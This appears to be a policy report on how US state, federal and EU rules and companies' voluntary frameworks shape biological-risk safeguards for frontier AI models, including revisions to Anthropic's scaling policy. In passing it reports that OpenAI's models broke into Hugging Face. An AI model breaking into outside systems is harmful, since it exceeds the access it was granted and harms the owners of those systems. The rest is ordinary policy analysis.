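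The accord does not require companies to hire such an auditor or publish the findings. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. According to the accord, laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

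State law could give it some indirect force. A large developer that falsely told the public it had an external auditor checking its biological controls would probably be making a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. California could fine the developer for the statement, but not for failing to hire an auditor.

### The attempt to override state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. He told the Commerce Department to identify such laws and the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. He also told agencies to look for ways to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws. He asked the communications regulator to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard, and his advisers to draft a law that would replace state rules with a federal framework.

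The order could not cancel a state law by itself. Under the US Constitution, the federal law that overrides conflicting state law consists of the Constitution, treaties, statutes passed by Congress, and regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress has given them. An executive order with no statute behind it does not change what California may require of a company.

The Justice Department can still ask a court to strike down a state law, for example by arguing that it burdens trade between states too heavily. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork sales that mostly affected farms outside the state. A company might have a better chance with a free speech claim, since the state acts require developers to publish statements about their models. In either case, the law stays in force unless a judge suspends it.

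Despite the order, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its law the following July. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the June 2026 order on frontier models contained nothing about overriding state laws.

### What Congress might do

Congress can override state law, and by the autumn of 2026 it faced pressure from several sources to legislate. In September, OpenAI asked it for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The company's proposals included testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and mandatory evaluations before deployment. Such rules could cover a dangerous model trained with relatively little computing power, which the state laws miss.

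For biological access controls, the questions about any federal bill are whether it sets minimum safeguards, whether it lets the government block a model's release, and how it affects state law.

**Minimum safeguards.** Several proposals would take the choice of safeguards away from developers. The most detailed, an unsigned paper titled *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels for models and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would publish the levels within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners based inside the companies would have full access to facilities and models to test whether the safeguards matched the risk.

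The paper compares this with the biosafety levels that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sets for laboratories, where more dangerous pathogens require stricter containment. The comparison is useful, but it makes the plan look a little better than it is. The CDC's levels are guidance, and become binding mostly through other rules and conditions on funding. Experts also have decades of experience with how particular pathogens spread and kill, but they still disagree about how to measure a model's biological uplift. The agencies would have half a year to settle that question, which developers' own staff have found very difficult. However, a common scale would end the present arrangement, in which each company decides both how dangerous its model is and how much protection it needs.

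Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, published an outline with a similar aim in October. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), NIST would write measurable standards for catastrophic risks, including biological ones, with specialised standards for open-source models. Nearly every other plan lacks these specialised standards, which would be hard to write because most of the usual safeguards stop working once a model's weights are published.

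Under Cantwell's outline, a covered model could not go on the market until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards. The hazard-scale paper does not say whether its examiners could block a model's release.

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, House members introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. The Center for American Progress describes this bill and another, the Frontier Act, as early attempts at the problem. The Center wants any such power to be temporary and to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional veto.

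Anthropic has drafted its own bill. In June, days before the Commerce Department's letter, Amodei wrote that the government should be able to block a model that presented "unacceptable risks" in light of an outside assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Politico obtained the company's confidential draft in October. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* reported that the government could block a model only if it threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reported that the Commerce Department would in effect be the only agency able to do so. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

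The state laws use these same figures to define a catastrophic risk. In California, they determine which dangers a company must plan for, whereas in Anthropic's draft they would limit what the government may do. Critics quoted in *Anthropic's AI Bill* (Tech Times UK, 2026) objected that technology companies would be choosing an acceptable number of deaths.

According to Tech Times UK, the draft would also require the risk to be imminent, which is a greater difficulty for biology. A cyberattack can follow a jailbreak within hours, but a person who gets good advice about a pathogen still has months of laboratory work to do, and the government will seldom know who that person is. If "imminent" meant that an attack was close, officials could almost never block a model on biological grounds, whereas they could act on test results alone if it meant that the dangerous ability already existed. Anthropic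 is the only company the government has cut off in this way, so it has an obvious interest in the narrower reading, but it also has better evidence than most of how an ill-defined power can go wrong.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which overrides stricter state rules. On 16 September, a coalition asked Senate leaders for a federal floor, binding standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The coalition warned against giving up strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards".

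The Senate was working on its own framework at the time. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had been preparing a draft with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte has long argued that national rules should replace differing state rules, so the treatment of state law was likely to be among the hardest parts to agree on. The hazard-scale paper doesn't address the subject, and it isn't among the six principles in Cantwell's outline.

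The choice would change what a company like Alder could lawfully do. Alder broke California law when it secretly switched off its biological filter for business customers, because this violated its published framework. A federal act that displaced the state laws and provided only for voluntary testing would make the same conduct lawful, unless another statute applied. A federal act that required effective filters would also prohibit Alder's later, openly announced decision to remove them, which no state law prohibits.

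None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

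## Whether the mandates changed what developers do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all added stronger biological safeguards by August 2025, the month the EU's duties began and five months before California's law took effect. The mandates therefore did not create these safeguards. The mandates may still have spread them to other companies, made them harder to drop, or changed what companies document. There is fairly good evidence about how the mandates affected documentation, but very little about how they affected the safeguards.

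### Voluntary promises before the laws

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined the following July. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test new models for dangers including biological weapons, and to protect unreleased model weights. They intended to keep the commitments until regulations covered the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking a commitment, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

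*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and scored 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on every question. They agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed that it had done what the question asked.

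The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple came last with 13.3%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered every danger on the agreed list, which included CBRN threats. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where eleven got zero and none got full marks. Wang and colleagues give the average for weight protection as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the company scores they describe average 17%.

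These scores measure disclosure more than behaviour. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, so a company could keep most of the others without telling anyone, and it had good reason not to describe its security in detail. Some scores are also too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

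The study could not establish whether the commitments changed what developers did. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the September group, but the original seven may have signed first because they already did most of what the White House wanted.

The promises companies made around the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 were closer to today's laws. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that twenty companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish safety frameworks. They also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories, never published a framework, even though publishing a document is one of the easier promises to keep.

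Seventeen Chinese developers made a separate pledge in December 2024 to assess the safety of their models before release. A survey that Zhang and colleagues cite found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. This matters for biology because several of these companies release their models' weights, which leaves them few controls other than testing.

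By 2025, publishing a framework was normal among the leading developers but patchy among the rest. In SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, California's legislature made a similar finding and concluded that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, although the act set no standard format. Three months earlier, Bommasani and colleagues had written that the industry "has not yet coalesced around norms for transparency". The two findings are compatible, because a company can publish a framework without giving enough information for anyone to check it.

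Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and noted that the bill's requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. CSIS compared state bills up to June 2026 and found that the most demanding ones had failed, while more modest bills that mirrored industry practice had become law. Mirroring existing practice helped the bills pass, but it also meant that the state laws could not have changed the leading companies much at first. Any large effect would have to come from other developers, or later, if a leading company wanted to retreat from those practices.

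### How much of the EU Code had precedents

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025) is the most direct test of whether a mandate codified existing practice. For each measure under the 16 safety and security commitments in the third draft of the EU Code, Stelling and colleagues searched the safety frameworks, model cards and other public documents of more than a dozen companies for relevant passages. They found passages from at least five companies for most of the measures.

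Little in the draft was therefore new to the industry. But a precedent shows only that a company wrote down something similar, and Stelling and colleagues warned that they were not judging legal compliance. The company may have committed to less than the measure requires, or its staff may not follow the procedure it described. A precedent at one company also doesn't show what companies without one do.

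Every commitment in the Code can have several precedents even if every company falls well short of following the whole Code. For example, if twelve companies each followed eight of the 16 commitments, spread evenly, every commitment would have six precedents, but each company would follow only half of the Code.

This helps explain how CSET could say the final Code went far beyond industry practice, only months after Stelling and colleagues found precedents for most of the draft. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), whose author had commented on the drafts, lists several requirements that went beyond common practice. Companies must estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, whereas most had only compared test scores with thresholds. They must also bring in outside evaluators and consider all four risks listed in the Code.

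The article gives cyberattack, manipulation and loss of control, but not biology, as examples of risks missing from company frameworks. The leading companies already considered biological risk, so what is new in the Code for biological controls is how thoroughly a company has to assess that risk.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported before the duties began. For biological safeguards, this is equivalent to signing the whole code, because the other two chapters cover transparency and copyright. The safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so most of the 21 signatures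 probably have no effect on biological risk.

Meta refused to sign the EU code of practice, even though signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Future of Life Institute's *Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta had also lobbied against California's SB 1047, opposed the RAISE Act through industry groups and called for federal law to override state rules.

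DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are also missing from the Commission's list. They and Meta have published the weights of major models. This makes the Code's requirement for robust safeguards hard to meet, which may partly explain their absence.

The signatures are weak evidence that the Code changed anyone's behaviour, because the companies that signed were mostly those that had less to change. Of the six companies that scored highest in Wang and colleagues' study, all but Meta signed. There appears to be no public account of how any company that did not sign has assessed biological risk to the Commission's satisfaction.

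### Changes in companies' commitments

Anthropic's voluntary safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), is the best record of how commitments change, because the company publishes each version with a list of revisions. The table lists the main changes at Anthropic, and a few at other companies, alongside the law at the time.

| Date | Change | Law at the time | Likeliest main cause |
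|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic replaces some exact testing rules with general ones, and outlines its future biological safeguards | EU AI Act adopted, but its duties for these models not yet in force | Experience with the first version |
| May 2025 | Anthropic turns on the safeguards, and narrows the range of insiders its security must stop | The same | A more capable model |
| July and August 2025 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind add biological safeguards; xAI publishes a framework | EU duties begin on 2 August | More capable models; for xAI, perhaps the EU rules |
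| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes a separate framework for SB 53 | SB 53 about to take effect | The law |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause, but keeps its existing biological safeguards | SB 53 and the EU duties in force | Competition and uncertain test results |
| May 2026 | Anthropic redefines its threshold for novel weapons | The same | A better description of the threat, according to Anthropic |
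| August 2026 | Anthropic narrows Fable 5's biological filter | Commission can impose fines from 2 August | Complaints from users and a better classifier |

Anthropic's October 2024 outline had four layers: access controls, real-time filters, slower monitoring of conversations, and rapid response to jailbreaks. Anthropic also planned to vet partners who needed looser safeguards. It had therefore designed most of its present system more than a year before SB 53 took effect.

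The EU AI Act had become law two months before that outline, and companies knew that duties for their models would follow, so they may have acted partly in anticipation. Anthropic (2026) gives a different explanation in its review of the RSP's first two and a half years. The company says the policy pushed it to build its biological filters, and that other developers adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic has an interest in concluding that its policy worked, but the dates are consistent with its account.

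Voluntary commitments could also weaken without any law. In May 2025, Anthropic revised its security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. The company argued that large-scale biological misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak than from stolen weights. That may be right, but the revision also made the standard easier to meet in the month the company first had to meet it.

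xAI's framework is the most plausible case of the EU rules affecting a company that was not among the first to act. xAI signed the safety chapter at the end of July 2025 and published the framework in August. But it had already promised a framework at Seoul and released a draft in February. The EU deadline may have sped up the final version, or xAI may have finished it then anyway.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, led developers to publish new documents. *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major technology company to publish a plan for complying with the act, on 19 December 2025. The plan, called the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers CBRN threats, cyberattacks, sabotage by AI and loss of control. The website TensorFeed reports that OpenAI followed in May 2026 with a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its existing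 Preparedness Framework.

A company that keeps two documents can put what the law requires in one and its wider ambitions in the other. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and that separate documents address the definitions in laws such as California's SB 53. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under the act. The state would have more trouble enforcing a promise about biological safeguards that appears only in the voluntary policy, though the ban on misleading statements would still apply.

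Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The May 2025 version allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the next threshold or if the stronger safeguards were in place. Anthropic had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean that the company would stop if it could not make a model safe enough.

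Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 removed that language. The old policy would have required Anthropic, at a later stage, to protect the weights against state-level attackers. The new version makes this a recommendation for the whole industry, along with several other measures that Anthropic had presented as its own commitments.

Anthropic still commits to keep or improve its existing biological safeguards (filters, access controls and security) for models that reach CB-1. For models that reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, it promises protections at least as strong, applied to more kinds of use. It publicly recommends a stricter CB-2 standard for the industry than it guarantees itself, which is that even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak a model reliably.

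The company gave three reasons for the revision. Its tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the thresholds, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it could not meet the highest requirements alone. It used biology to illustrate the first problem. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. Longer studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

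None of these reasons is about legal liability. The revision came less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and having a separate compliance document may have made the voluntary one easier to loosen. However, the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor moved ahead without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, acknowledges in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the old policy had nevertheless given the impression of a binding promise.

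SB 53 did preserve Anthropic's coverage of some risks other than biology. Version 3.0 of the RSP removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, but the December compliance framework covers all of them. The law's definition of catastrophic risk gives Anthropic a reason to keep addressing them in that framework, however it changes the RSP. Biology remained in both documents, so the law made no visible difference to whether Anthropic addressed it.

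The revision also seems to conflict with the promise companies made in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, but nobody could penalise Anthropic for that.

Anthropic redefined CB-2, its threshold for novel weapons, on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Fable 5. It then made the close judgement that Mythos 5 had not reached the new threshold. The timing does not show that Anthropic changed the threshold to get a convenient result, and the company restricted research biology in the model anyway. Anthropic published the changes in wording, but outsiders can't easily tell whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

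In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biological filter five days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers. A company mainly worried about fines would have had more reason to keep the strict filter longer, so the needs of ordinary users explain this change better than the law does.

Much less is known about how other companies' biological commitments changed. No published study appears to compare successive versions of all the main frameworks, and such a study would cover only what companies wrote. To find out whether the safeguards themselves improved, researchers would need several developers to repeatedly measure and publish their filters' performance and coverage.

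### What happened when factories had to write plans

Researchers know much more about an older kind of law that also made companies write their own plans. In the 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to review their production processes and plan how to reduce toxic pollution. The laws did not prescribe the methods or the size of the reduction.

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare how pollution changed at plants under the planning laws with how it changed at plants in other states. Looking at changes keeps lasting differences between plants, such as size, from distorting the comparison. The plants in other states show what would probably have happened without the laws, since both groups faced the same national economy and federal rules.

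Plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% relative to other plants, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution. The effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the plants had made most of the cheap improvements by then or because planning had become routine paperwork.

This is good evidence that a self-written plan can achieve something, but a poor basis for predicting how SB 53 will affect biological safeguards. A plant that studies its waste may find it has been throwing away expensive chemicals, so its plan can pay for itself. A biological filter costs the developer money and drives away customers, while most of the benefit goes to the public. Many of the plants may also have been examining their pollution closely for the first time, whereas the leading AI developers had published frameworks before any law required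 them.

Researchers also have far less to measure with AI mandates. Plants report their toxic releases in pounds every year, but nobody can count the biological attacks that a filter prevented. Bennear could compare plants in the planning states with thousands elsewhere. SB 53 covers perhaps five to eight developers, and the EU's rules apply to nearly all of them too, so there is no similar group of developers free of these rules to compare them with.

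If the comparison holds at all, it suggests that the state laws will most help developers that have never had to write a biological safety plan. It also suggests checking whether any improvement lasts. Illinois's yearly audit might help keep planning from becoming routine, if the auditors do more than confirm that the paperwork exists.

### Could the mandates make controls weaker?

The state laws give companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because precise ones are easy to break. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had completed one round of tests three days late and had fallen short of the letter of its policy in three other areas, though it considered the risk minimal in each case. Under SB 53, a similar delay could violate the duty to comply with a published framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise a company not to commit to a specific number of days.

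Yet Anthropic loosened its promises that same month, when no state could have fined it. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, and dropped its rules on how much computing to spend drawing out a model's abilities and on keeping a fixed safety buffer. It explained that exact methods went out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer. So some vagueness is an honest response to uncertainty. SB 53 adds a legal motive for vagueness, but nobody appears to have measured whether frameworks became less specific after January 2026.

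Developers may also have an incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold if doing so triggers expensive safeguards. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic had this concern about its old policy. The EU Code can create the same incentive, because a signatory must say in advance what safeguards each risk tier would require. The Code's safety margins and outside evaluators should make it harder to defend a self-serving judgement that a model is below a threshold.

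Companies may also treat the legal minimum as enough. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act does not require a company to reduce even a substantial catastrophic risk that it has found in a deployed system. If the company's framework also promised little, an executive who wanted to save money on a biological filter could truthfully tell the board that the company was complying with the law.

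So far there is no clear case of a mandate changing what a developer does. In February, when SB 53 was already in force, Anthropic revised its voluntary policy to introduce public Risk Reports every three to six months, in more detail than the law requires. It also committed to disclose noteworthy gaps between the safeguards it described and those it used. The August 2026 report revealed the contractor conversations that had gone without biological filters, and that disclosure followed from the voluntary policy.

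The main reply to these worries is that a law can stop careless companies from taking customers from careful ones by skipping safeguards. Suppose Alder, the hypothetical developer, keeps a strict biological filter while its rival Birch has none. Drug companies tired of blocked requests move to Birch. Alder can keep its filter and lose the business, or remove it and leave both models easier to misuse. A law requiring both companies to maintain effective safeguards would take away Birch's advantage.

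This is close to Anthropic's explanation for its February revision. The company argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Williams and Freund accept that this problem is real, but argue that Anthropic should therefore press harder for strong regulation. Anthropic has since published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which introduces its proposal to give governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments.

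The argument supports some mandates much better than others. Under the state laws, Birch can publish a framework that relies on refusal training and includes no filter, then follow it faithfully and gain the same customers as before. The EU Code comes closer to solving the problem, although each company would still propose its own definition of acceptable risk. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic gave up its implied promise to pause and gave competition as a main reason, so the act had evidently not removed that pressure.

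Voluntary policies can only partly substitute for mandates. Anthropic says it will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if the safeguard greatly reduces risk and costs Anthropic no more than it costs the competitor, but it does not promise to delay a model while it does so. Williams and Freund worry that other companies could cite Anthropic's revision as a reason to weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports. Zhang and colleagues quote the policy director of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, who feared a "frog-boiling effect" in which danger rises gradually, with no clear point at which anyone must stop.

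The laws offer more protection against a quiet retreat. According to Wu, Anthropic said SB 53 would prevent companies from quietly abandoning their transparency commitments as models improved. Anthropic's own retreat in February does not test this, because the company announced the change and explained it at length. A harder test would be a developer less known for safety that wanted to remove a biological filter to save money. No developer appears to have openly removed one for that reason since SB 53 took effect, though a secret removal might go unnoticed.
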